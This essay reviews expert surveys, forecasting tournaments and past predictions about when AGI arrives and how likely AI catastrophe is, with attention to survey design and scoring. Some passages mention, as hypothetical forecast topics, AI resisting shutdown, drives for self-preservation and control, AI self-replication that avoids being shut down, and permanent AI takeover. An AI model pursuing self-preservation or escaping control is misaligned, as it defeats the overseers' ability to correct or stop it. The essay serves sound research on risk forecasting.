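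Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. This is possible, since someone who has never considered why an AI might resist being switched off may see no problem. But people who already worry about AI are also more likely to read about its dangers. Joining an AI safety group could also explain both the knowledge and the worry, since members learn the field's vocabulary and might pick up the worry from colleagues rather than the research. Sceptics who look into the subject, find it unconvincing and stop reading would also weaken any link between knowledge and scepticism. A survey taken at a single moment can't distinguish these explanations.

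People can also know an argument without knowing its name. Half of Field's respondents agreed that sufficiently advanced AIs would develop drives for self-preservation and control, though most barely knew the term "instrumental convergence". The most worried respondents knew slightly less about standard machine learning, so a sceptic could use the same data to argue that worry comes from not knowing how AI works.

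Field did run a small experiment, randomly assigning respondents to read one of four passages: a warning about AI by Stuart Russell, Bill Joy's essay on the dangers of new technologies, a vivid account of the near future by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a *Wired* article that didn't mention extinction. Respondents' views moved slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the *Wired* article had much the same effect as the warnings. This counts a little against the idea that sceptics only need to hear the arguments. But the reading took under five minutes, and only 87 people finished the experiment, or about 22 for each passage. A better test would teach the subject properly to a random half of a large group of researchers and compare the two halves months later.

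### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

Most of these surveys questioned people only once. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) introduced LEAP, a panel that asks the same people for forecasts every month for three years. It began in June 2025 with 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. It also includes 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Panellists explain their reasoning in writing. For most questions, the organisers can eventually score the forecasts against what happened.

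Surveying the same people again makes changes of opinion easier to interpret, because a shift between surveys with different respondents can mean either that experts changed their minds or that different experts replied. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), published by the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the panel, reports one such comparison. Wave 8 of the monthly survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, repeated a question from the first wave about how important AI would be by 2040. The question used a ten-point scale where 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. Among people who answered both times, the average expert's expectation rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the average superforecaster's from 7.50 to 7.89.

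Wave 8 also included questions about AGI, defined as a commercially available AI system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. Panellists first estimated the chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system exists. The median expert and the median superforecaster both said 80%. Panellists then assumed that this would happen and estimated when. The median expert gave a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The median superforecaster's 50% date was 2047.

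The 50% chance that experts give AGI by 2050 assumes that AGI comes this century, which they consider 80% likely. The overall chance is therefore about 40% by 2050 (80% × 50%) and 60% by 2065 (80% × 75%), reaching 50% somewhere in between. These figures are approximate because the expert with the median answer to one question may not have the median answer to the other.

The date can't be compared directly with Grace and colleagues' 2047 either, because their definition also required machines to do physical work and to be cheaper than people. The answer to LEAP's question also depends on what the panel will think in the future. Someone who expects AGI in 2035 might answer 2040 because they think the panel will argue about it until then. The panellists answered in the spring of 2026, before AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September, so they may have changed their minds since.

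### LEAP's estimates of catastrophe

In Wave 9, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, panellists estimated the chance of a catastrophe caused by AI in which more than 10% of the world's population dies within five years. They answered once on the assumption that AI progress up to 2030 is slow, leaving AI as a capable assistant, and once on the assumption that it is rapid, so that AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's answers:

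| Catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

With rapid progress, the risk is about twelve times as high by 2030 and five times as high by 2050 and 2100. Slowing AI down might not cut the risk by the same factor, because a world with rapid progress may differ in other ways. For instance, governments may be competing and have chosen not to regulate. Assuming rapid progress, the median expert gave a 15% chance of a catastrophe of this size from any cause by 2100, so AI would account for most of the danger.

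Panellists who expected more risk and those who expected less agreed that fast progress leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller accidents to come first and prompt governments to act. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an event driven by AI would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage.

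The 10% in this table and the 10% that AI researchers gave in 2023 for losing control of AI are estimates for different events, so the first doesn't confirm the second. An AI that took permanent control of the world but killed few people would count as severe disempowerment in the 2023 survey but not as a catastrophe in LEAP. An engineered virus that killed 15% of humanity would count in LEAP, but not in the 2023 survey if civilisation recovered.

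### Shares reported as probabilities

LEAP's first report, in 2025, shows how easily survey answers can be misreported. The organisers described slow, moderate and rapid progress up to 2030 and asked what percentage of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that each description fitted best. On average, experts predicted that 23% of panellists would choose "rapid", but Murphy and colleagues reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

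Suppose an expert thinks there is only a 10% chance that progress will be rapid. If it is, they expect 90% of panellists to say so. If it isn't, they expect 15% to say so anyway, because people will disagree about how to describe what happened. The share they should expect is:

0.10 × 90% + 0.90 × 15% = 22.5%

This expert would answer about 23% despite believing that rapid progress has a 10% chance. Another expert might give the same answer while believing that rapid progress has no chance, because they are certain that progress will be moderate and that 23% of panellists will misjudge it.

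The organisers asked about panellists' votes because votes can be counted in 2030 and the forecasts scored, whereas nobody can objectively check whether progress was "rapid". After two readers pointed out the problem, Murphy and colleagues changed the report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose "rapid". The new wording was accurate, but it couldn't show what the experts believed about progress itself. Some experts had probably misread the question too, as at least one superforecaster later said he had.

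The descriptions may also have influenced the answers. Even the slow scenario had AI doing about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person a day, and robots loading dishwashers in some homes. Panellists who expected less still had to choose one of the three, and a list whose slowest option includes this much progress could make large advances seem normal.

### Pace or effects

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, used similar descriptions but asked experts for the probability of each. They invited 4,866 experts and ended up with 69 economists and 52 specialists from AI companies and policy organisations, about 2.5% of those invited. The survey took eight hours on average, and they paid participants $100 an hour. On average, the economists gave slow progress a 39% chance, moderate progress 47% and rapid progress 14%.

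The researchers wanted to know why forecasts of AI's economic effects differ. Two economists may disagree about how fast AI will improve, or only about what it would do to the economy. The economist Tom Cunningham had argued that most of the disagreement was about how fast AI will improve.

To separate the two, Karger and colleagues collected each economist's forecasts of growth, including how uncertain they were, both overall and assuming rapid progress. They then worked out how much the forecasts would vary if someone picked a scenario according to its probability, then picked an economist, and then picked a growth rate from that economist's range. Statisticians measure such variation as variance, which can be divided into parts that add up to the total. For American economic growth in 2030, the parts were:

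| | Each economist's own uncertainty | Disagreement between economists |
|---|---|---|
| Growth within a scenario | 78.7% | 16.1% |
| Differences between scenarios | 4.9% | 0.3% |

Most of the variation came from each economist's own uncertainty. Nearly all of the disagreement between economists was about what growth would be in a given scenario, and very little was about which scenario would happen. The pattern was stronger for the share of adults in the labour force in 2050, where disagreement about the outcome in a given scenario contributed 39.7% and disagreement about which scenario would happen contributed 0.2%.

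The economists disagreed about the pace of AI. A quarter of them gave slow progress a chance of 17% or less, and another quarter gave it 60% or more. This has little effect on their growth forecasts because most of them think growth would be similar either way. The median forecast was 2.5% a year overall and 3.3% with rapid progress, so raising the chance of rapid progress from 7% to 20% would add only about a tenth of a percentage point to expected growth. The same change would add more than three points for someone who thinks rapid progress would bring growth of 30% a year, a figure some economists have discussed.

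Karger and colleagues acknowledge that their sample may leave out people with the most extreme expectations. They also note that two people may picture different machines when they imagine "rapid progress", in which case some of the apparent disagreement about economics is really about AI. The survey displayed past growth rates prominently, which may have kept forecasts close to those rates.

Economic growth is a very different question from the control of a superintelligence, and the same analysis might give a different result for control. But if people mainly disagree about what powerful AI would do, asking more machine-learning researchers when it will arrive won't reduce that disagreement much. Experts' fields also made little difference to their forecasts in the first three waves of LEAP. Comparisons between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists were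 statistically significant in 32 of 408 cases, when about 20 would be expected by chance.

### What surveys can settle

Surveys are useful for correcting false claims about what experts think. In 2023, 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction, which is evidence against the claim that no serious AI researcher fears catastrophe. The same survey is also evidence against the claim that researchers expect doom, since 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Winikoff's statement that experts generally don't believe in superintelligence also fits poorly with the surveys. Grace and colleagues found that the median researcher gave a 60% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions within 30 years of machines being able to do every task. The figure had been 50% in 2016, the year before Winikoff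 wrote.

Surveys are much worse at showing which experts are right than at showing what experts think. Sarma and colleagues report that a quarter of LEAP's experts gave AI at least an 81% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics by 2040, while another quarter gave it 30% or less. Readers couldn't tell from those numbers which group to believe before OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof in September 2026. There is still no comparable result to help them judge experts' views on whether people could control a superintelligence.

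Averaging more answers doesn't remove a mistake that everyone shares. If Grace and colleagues had surveyed ten times as many researchers, they would have measured both dates more precisely, but the gap between 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations would probably have remained. Müller and Bostrom wrote that their aim was to "gauge the perception", not to get well-founded predictions, and a large sample doesn't make perceptions well-founded.

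## Forecasting tournaments and structured debates between experts

People who answer a survey usually gain nothing by being right and seldom hear why others disagree. Some researchers have therefore paid forecasters for accuracy, put people with opposing views on the same team, or shown experts each other's reasons and let them revise their answers.

The best-known attempt is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which researchers affiliated with the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. About half of its 169 participants were superforecasters, and the others were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics or other threats. If the experts supplied knowledge and the superforecasters supplied skill with probabilities, the two groups might agree on better estimates than either could make alone.

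### How the tournament worked

Ezra Karger, an economist who helped run the tournament, described its four stages in a podcast interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024):

1. Participants made their forecasts alone.
2. Superforecasters joined teams of superforecasters, experts joined teams of experts, and they discussed and revised their forecasts.
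3. The organisers merged each team of superforecasters with a team of experts, and everyone revised again.
4. The merged teams looked at other teams' forecasts and made their last changes.

Everyone estimated the chances of catastrophe and extinction by 2030, 2050 and 2100. As in LEAP, a catastrophe meant that more than 10% of the world's population died within five years. Extinction meant that the population fell below 5,000. Participants also answered shorter-term questions, such as how much the most expensive AI training run would cost by 2024. They wrote more than five million words explaining their forecasts.

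Participants could win money for accurate short-term forecasts and for explanations that their teammates voted most useful. The organisers could not wait until 2100 to pay for the long-term forecasts, and they could not pay anyone for correctly predicting extinction, so they also rewarded participants for predicting each other's answers.

### Scoring questions that may never resolve

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, had tested this idea before the tournament. They divided forecasters with good records into two groups and asked each person to predict the median forecast of the other group, with larger prizes for closer predictions.

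They explain the incentive with three imaginary forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who win only if they all give the same estimate of how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each can say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after careful modelling. They could all win by giving the same lazy answer. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the careful modelling, and that anyone who does it will reach her number, they have to do it too if they want to win.

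In a randomised experiment, forecasters who used reciprocal scoring were about as accurate as forecasters scored against real outcomes. Both groups did better than a third group with no incentive to be accurate. This shows that reciprocal scoring makes people try harder. But the researchers could measure accuracy only on questions with known answers, so the experiment doesn't show that trying harder gives good answers about extinction.

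The example also assumes that careful people reach the same answer, which they don't on AI. If the whole group shares a mistake, a forecaster earns more by predicting the mistake than by correcting it. Karger and Monrad's team had a partial answer for facts that only a few people know. If each of 50 forecasters has an independent 10% chance of finding a fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. This doesn't help with a bias that all 50 share.

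In the tournament, the participants who were best at predicting others' forecasts gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023). This might mean that better judges worry less, or it might not reflect any special insight. People often assume that others think as they do, and most participants gave fairly low estimates, so someone with a low estimate could have predicted the others well by making that assumption.

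### What the two groups predicted

The median forecasts for 2100 were:

| Event by 2100 | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.5% | 0.07% |
| Extinction from natural causes, such as an asteroid | 0.004% | About the same |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |

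For AI and nuclear war, the table's experts are specialists in the subject. AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI about eight times as high as superforecasters did. The two groups agreed about asteroids, whose past impacts give forecasters a starting frequency, so the experts weren't simply more worried about everything. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* (2023), Scott Alexander noticed that the groups also agreed about global warming and about how often the World Health Organization would declare emergencies. They disagreed about things that have never happened, such as global nuclear war or an AI attack.

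Participants who gave higher estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give higher estimates for engineered diseases and nuclear weapons. They may therefore disagree about AI partly because they disagree about how fragile civilisation is, and knowing how neural networks work doesn't help much in answering that question.

The groups were closer on what AI would be able to do. The experts' median date for an advanced AI system, which the organisers defined by a long list of abilities, was 2046, and the superforecasters' was 2060. Experts expected AI to have written three *New York Times* bestsellers by 2038, and superforecasters expected this by 2050. But experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, while superforecasters gave 2% to 3%. After the tournament, the organisers asked superforecasters to assume that AGI would exist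 by 2070. Their median for extinction from AI rose from 0.38% to 1%, a third of the figure experts had given without that assumption. As with the economists who forecast growth, most of the disagreement was about the effects of powerful AI.

### Why few people changed their minds

After months of discussion, in which participants could earn money by persuading others, the two groups still disagreed widely. *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger 2023), the tournament's first full report, describes "minimal convergence of beliefs".

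Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) write in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that this would be puzzling if participants had weighed the evidence methodically. They find it less puzzling if participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and felt free to do so because nobody would embarrass them by scoring their distant forecasts. In support, they report that the participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the long term but not for the short term, and overestimated how worried others were. The pattern fits their explanation, but would also appear if those participants sincerely expected the danger to come later.

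Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part and was worried about AI, also criticised the tournament, in an account that Alexander quotes at length. He "didn't notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning" and thought he knew as much about AI risk as any expert he met. To him, the organisers seemed to have chosen people with some respectable publication on AI, nuclear, climate or biological risks. Many superforecasters suspected that recent progress in AI was hype, and he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. Alexander added that some of the "AI experts" might have been people who made robot arms and had never come across the arguments about extinction.

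McCluskey saw only a small fraction of the 169 participants, so he couldn't say how many machine-learning specialists took part. If there were few, the 3% figure is not the opinion of the people who build AI systems. But a panel of such people might have given a similar number, since the median machine-learning researcher in Grace and colleagues' survey gave 5% for a broader outcome that included permanent disempowerment.

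He also thought that the organisers had spread the debate too thinly over dozens of questions. Other participants, commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, recalled waiting more than a week for replies and doubted that written comment threads suited such complicated subjects. One suspected that strong team identities had made people stubborn.

The sample may have been unusual too. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the Effective Altruism movement, where concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. In Rodriguez and Harris's interview, Karger said that three superforecasters had refused to take part because they thought the experts were wrong about the risks. Some of the most worried experts may have been too busy working on the dangers to spend 50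 hours forecasting them. Selection may therefore have raised the superforecasters' median, and it could have moved the experts' median in either direction.

### Accuracy by 2025

By mid-2025 the organisers could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) reports that superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than educated members of the public.

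Individual participants did no better than two simple rules, one predicting that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate by about one standard deviation, enough to do slightly better than the no-change rule but not better than extending the trend. The rules had an advantage because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. A rule that predicts no change looks accurate until something changes abruptly, which is what people who worry about superintelligence expect.

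The two groups did differ on AI. They had given these probabilities to what actually happened on three tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for the world's best school students:

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 25.0% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
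| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal level at the Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% | |

Suppose that in 2022 someone thought experts and superforecasters were equally likely to be the better guide to AI, odds of 1 to 1. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The experts had given this outcome 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters had, so the odds become 3.7 to 1, or a probability of about 79% that the experts are the better guide.

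One event can't justify that much confidence. Both groups thought a gold medal very unlikely, and the experts were just less wrong. Someone who knew nothing about AI but gave every exciting milestone a 50% chance would have beaten the superforecasters on this question by 22 to 1, but lost to them on all the milestones that nobody reached. The result also drew attention because it was surprising. If AI had missed the gold medal, the odds would have moved only to 1.07 to 1 in favour of the superforecasters, and few people would have mentioned it.

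Multiplying all four ratios gives odds of about 65 to 1 for the experts, but that figure is valid only if the four results are independent. They aren't, because language models improved faster than expected, which raised scores on all four tests. Anyone who had learned in 2022 how well AI would do on one test would have raised their forecasts for the others.

Experts also overestimated progress in climate technology. The median expert thought that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster thought $4.50. It cost $7.50. Experts forecast that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air, and superforecasters forecast 0.32 million. The true figure was 0.01 million. Experts may expect fast progress in the technologies they study, which would have made their forecasts more accurate for AI but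 less accurate for hydrogen.

Giving the experts 79% of the weight, rather than weighting the two groups equally, would only raise the estimated risk of extinction from 1.7% to 2.4%. It isn't clear that the Olympiad should affect these weights at all, since predicting how well AI does mathematics is different from predicting whether it will kill everyone. The organisers found that participants' accuracy on the short-term questions had close to zero correlation with their long-term risk estimates, and none of the correlations was statistically significant.

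More questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. The question relies on his judgment because there is no agreed test for AGI. Experts gave a 9% chance that he will say so, and superforecasters gave 1%.

### Eight weeks of argument between 22 people

The organisers wondered whether the groups would have moved closer to agreement if they had discussed only AI. In April and May 2023 they ran an "adversarial collaboration", in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. They recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, as Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. Staff at the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and others in the Effective Altruism community recommended the worried participants, all of whom were domain experts. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters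 and two were domain experts.

They estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Such a catastrophe meant either extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. A permanent AI takeover that left billions of people alive and prosperous would not have counted.

The median worried participant went from 25% to 20%, while the median sceptic went from 0.10% to 0.12%. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had started paying attention to AI after the release of GPT-4, a reason that didn't come from the sceptics' arguments. The researchers chose people who disagreed strongly, so the gap is much larger than the one in the tournament and doesn't show how far apart experts and superforecasters usually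 are.

Lack of effort doesn't seem to explain the result. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. The researchers also found that each side could summarise the other's arguments well. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's own account of the project was less sure of this. The sceptics' summary of the worried group's position left out the point that group had put first in its own summary, that humanity survives only if many things go right.

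Participants then looked for "cruxes", questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics gave this about a 1% chance, but said it would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. The worried group would become less worried if years passed without such a finding. The researchers weighted each answer by how likely participants thought it was, and calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

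This is partly arithmetic, because people who are consistent must expect their future estimates to average out at their present one, or they should change it now. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can say that a piece of evidence would raise their estimate to 10% only if they think that evidence has at most a 1% chance of appearing. A confident sceptic therefore can't expect to change their mind much, however open to evidence they are. The figure of about one point measures what participants expected to happen, but the sceptics' estimate would become ten times as high if an evaluator did find an AI that could copy itself and avoid shutdown.

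Arguments about the next few years of AI progress mattered little, and neither AI's near-term effect on the economy nor most measures of its abilities made good cruxes. Participants said they would learn a lot from whether their own peers changed their minds. If so, the opinions within each group depend partly on one another, like those of Goldman's experts who share a source.

### Agreement over a thousand years

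The two sides were much closer when the researchers asked about the next thousand years. The worried group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, that AI would cause extinction, halve the human population, or make people's lives very bad. Both groups also expected AI to outperform people at thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. The sceptics put the chance of this at 90% and the worried group at 88%. But the worried group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

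Karger took this to mean that much of the disagreement is about when AI will become dangerous. That is probably right, but the thousand-year question both allowed more time and counted outcomes much milder than extinction. A sceptic's 30% could come mostly from futures in which AI makes people miserable, while a worried participant's 40% came mostly from extinction within decades. Nobody will ever score these forecasts, and many participants said they weren't confident about such distant events.

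Rosenberg and colleagues traced the rest of the disagreement to different starting points. The sceptics assumed the world usually changes slowly. The worried group started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal for others, as when humans reached new continents and most of the large mammals there died out. This group also trusted long theoretical arguments more than the sceptics did.

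Commenters on the institute's account debated whether that trust was reasonable. One suggested that it followed from the position, because a person who says the future will be unlike the past has to explain why, while a sceptic can just point to the past. Another replied that this doesn't make the explanation more likely to be true. This commenter said that long arguments about the future have usually been wrong, and that one that fails to persuade intelligent people with good forecasting records is probably not strong enough to be an exception. The commenter also thought that worried people had more reason to be biased, because if they are right, they are among the most important people in history.

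### A Delphi study of 24 risks

In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues used a different method to get experts to learn from each other, a Delphi study. Experts in a Delphi study answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and revise their own over several rounds. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague. The study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), had three rounds with 272 experts, who rated 24 kinds of risk from AI. Each expert judged the severity only of risks they knew about.

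The experts estimated the chance that each risk would have catastrophic results by late 2030. Assuming organisations and governments carried on as they were, the average estimate was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The highest were 21.5% for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or designing weapons, and 21.0% for people using AI in weapons and cyberattacks. When experts assumed that governments and companies would take sensible, cost-effective precautions, both figures fell to about 12%. The risk from AI that pursues the wrong goals fell by 8 percentage points to 9%, and none of the 24 risks fell below 5%.

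These numbers look far more alarming than the tournament's, mainly because "catastrophic" meant something much milder. A million deaths were enough, and so was $100 billion in financial losses, which is less than the damage Hurricane Katrina did in 2005. Global harm to things that are hard to measure, such as democracy or privacy, also counted. The tournament required about 800 million deaths, and Saeri and colleagues note that its estimates for AI by 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%. An expert thinking about an expensive cyberattack and one thinking about an engineered plague could both have answered 20%.

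Saeri and colleagues warn that the figures summarise experts' beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies. They also warn against concluding that the experts think at least one catastrophe is very likely, because the study didn't assess that probability and the catastrophes are probably correlated. Unlike the tournament, the study had no superforecasters for comparison and no prizes for accuracy. The experts agreed more about who was most exposed to the risks, and who should deal with them, than about which risks to worry about. When everyone picked their top three concerns from the full list, the most popular choice, weapons and cyberattacks, got only 27%.

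### Whether to defer to superforecasters

Of the groups in these studies, only the superforecasters had a measured record of good forecasting. They had also heard the experts' case at length, and mostly weren't persuaded. Someone who has to choose whom to believe without judging the arguments could reasonably count both facts in the superforecasters' favor. The question also partly concerns the kind of events superforecasters are used to predicting. For AI to kill everyone, governments would have to fail to regulate it, and armies and police forces fail to stop it. Machine-learning researchers have no special practice at predicting such things.

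Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolved within about two years. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that most of what researchers know about forecasting comes from events with a probability between 20% and 80%. The dispute over extinction is whether the risk is 3% or 0.38%, and almost no one has tested whether people can distinguish between such small probabilities. Superforecasters also did worse than experts on the AI questions that have resolved. The choice between the two groups matters less than it did for the timing of AGI, since LEAP's experts and superforecasters gave similar dates in 2026.

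Some critics say that superforecasters don't understand the arguments about superintelligence, so we shouldn't defer to them on it at all. McCluskey's account of his team gives this some support, and other teams may have been similar. But the sceptics in the 2023 collaboration spent a median of 80 hours on AI alone and still put the risk at about one in a thousand. They may have been wrong, but ignorance of the arguments is not a good explanation for their view.

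Alexander, who had put the chance of extinction from AI at 33%, asked in Astral Codex Ten whether the tournament should change his mind. He admitted that his usual excuses for disagreeing with experts did not apply, since these participants had decent incentives and understood probability. But McCluskey's description of their arguments made Alexander less willing to defer, because he had heard those arguments before and thought them bad. He lowered his estimate to between 20% and 25%, and pointed out that the experts and superforecasters had also refused to defer to each other.

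His compromise is hard to defend as a calculation, because someone who trusted the tournament would end up near 3% or lower, and someone who thought its participants had reasoned badly would hardly change their estimate. It is easier to defend as an admission that he might be a poor judge of the arguments himself.

Karger suggests trying both the experts' and the superforecasters' numbers in any calculation that depends on them, rather than choosing one group or averaging the two. Averaging assumes that the truth lies between them, and both could be too high or too low. Matt Clancy tried both in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), a study of whether the benefits of faster science outweigh the danger that it makes biological catastrophes easier to cause. He called the tournament's forecasts the gold standard for estimating that danger, but warned that they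 weren't necessarily correct. His results depended heavily on which group's numbers he used. Karger says the right response in such a case is to be less sure of the answer.

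## Past predictions checked against what happened

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament has only three years of scored results, but people have been publishing dates for human-level AI since at least 1950, and many of those dates have passed. In 1957 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two of the founders of AI, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. No computer beat the reigning champion in a match until 1997. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

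### How far ahead people put human-level AI

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala studied past predictions about AI in *How We're Predicting AI* (2012). Two researchers at the Singularity Institute, which later became MIRI, had collected 257 of them from the online literature, dating from 1950 to 2012. Ninety-five gave a date for human-level AI, and Armstrong reduced each one to a single year so that he and Sotala could see how far off people had thought it was.

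More than a third of the predicted dates were roughly 15 to 25 years ahead. People tended to choose this range whether they were writing in the 1960s or the 2000s, so the expected arrival kept moving later. Predictions that had already failed looked much like those that were still open. Armstrong and Sotala found no evidence for the popular theory that people choose dates just within their own expected lifetimes.

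Predictions of human-level AI have often put it about twenty years away. That distance is convenient for forecasters because it is near enough to make the subject seem important and far enough away that few people will remember the forecast. But the pattern may partly reflect who publishes predictions, since someone who expects human-level AI in 300 years has little reason to write an article about it.

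Armstrong and Sotala also reported that 62 predictions by experts looked much like 33 by non-experts, which seemed a good reason to ignore AI researchers on the subject. In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, found that this result came from a spreadsheet error. The data didn't record who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded how each person reached their prediction, in which "expert authority" could mean an expert's unexplained intuition or a non-expert's reliance on experts. Ray Kurzweil, Rodney Brooks and Hans Moravec were in both groups because they gave reasons for some predictions and not others. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made a mistake.

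When AI Impacts sorted the predictors by occupation instead, researchers working on general AI expected it sooner than other AI researchers did, though this doesn't show which group was more accurate. Even if the original comparison had been sound, it would have shown only that experts and non-experts gave similar dates, and people can give similar dates for good or bad reasons. The clustering of dates doesn't depend on the faulty column, so it is still a reason to be wary when someone says AGI is 20 years away.

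### Two Millennium problems in one year

In August and September 2025, LEAP's organisers asked about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematical problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. Mathematicians had solved only one. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert gave AI a 10% chance of solving another, or substantially helping to solve it, by the end of 2027, rising to 20% for 2030 and 60% for 2040. Superforecasters, the public and every category of expert gave broadly similar answers, so expertise made little difference to the forecasts.

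A year later, on 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that 10,000 AI agents had resolved the Navier–Stokes problem. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that the proof had passed a check in Lean, a programming language for verifying mathematics. On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, according to the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026). The median expert had given such a result a 10% chance of happening by the end of 2027, but it happened twice in 2026.

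LEAP may still record the answer for 2027 as "no". Under Murphy and colleagues' published rules, a "yes" requires credible reports of a solution from the Clay Mathematics Institute. Most of a panel of five specialist mathematicians must also agree that the AI's contribution was original, important and probably impossible without AI. Clay won't consider a solution until an approved outlet has published it, at least two years have passed, and mathematicians around the world generally accept it. Even if such an outlet had published OpenAI's proof on the day it was announced, Clay couldn't consider it before September 2028.

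LEAP's rules don't mention the prize itself, so a proof might count before Clay awards it. AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic* (2026) reports that Clay praised the proof but won't pay until mathematicians understand it, because a computer check alone doesn't satisfy the prize rules. LEAP's organisers would have to decide whether a statement like this counts as a report of a solution. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that OpenAI doesn't intend to claim the prize for Navier–Stokes, but Clay doesn't accept direct submissions anyway.

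Dan Mayland, a superforecaster and co-author of LEAP, noticed the two-year rule in advance. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, he explained that he gave 2% for 2027 because of the rule, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. Clay took more than seven years to award its only prize so far, for the Poincaré conjecture. A similar delay for Navier–Stokes would last until late 2033, so the answer for 2030 could also be "no".

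This matters for the scores. The Brier score, a standard measure of accuracy, is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. For 2030 they would be:

| Forecast | Clay recognises a solution by the end of 2030 | Clay doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Median expert, 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| Mayland, 40% | 0.36 | 0.16 |

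Mayland was right to expect more of AI than the median expert did, but he will score worse than that expert if the Clay institute is slow. A resolvable question lets everyone agree on the result, but this result depends on the institute's timetable as well as on what AI can do.

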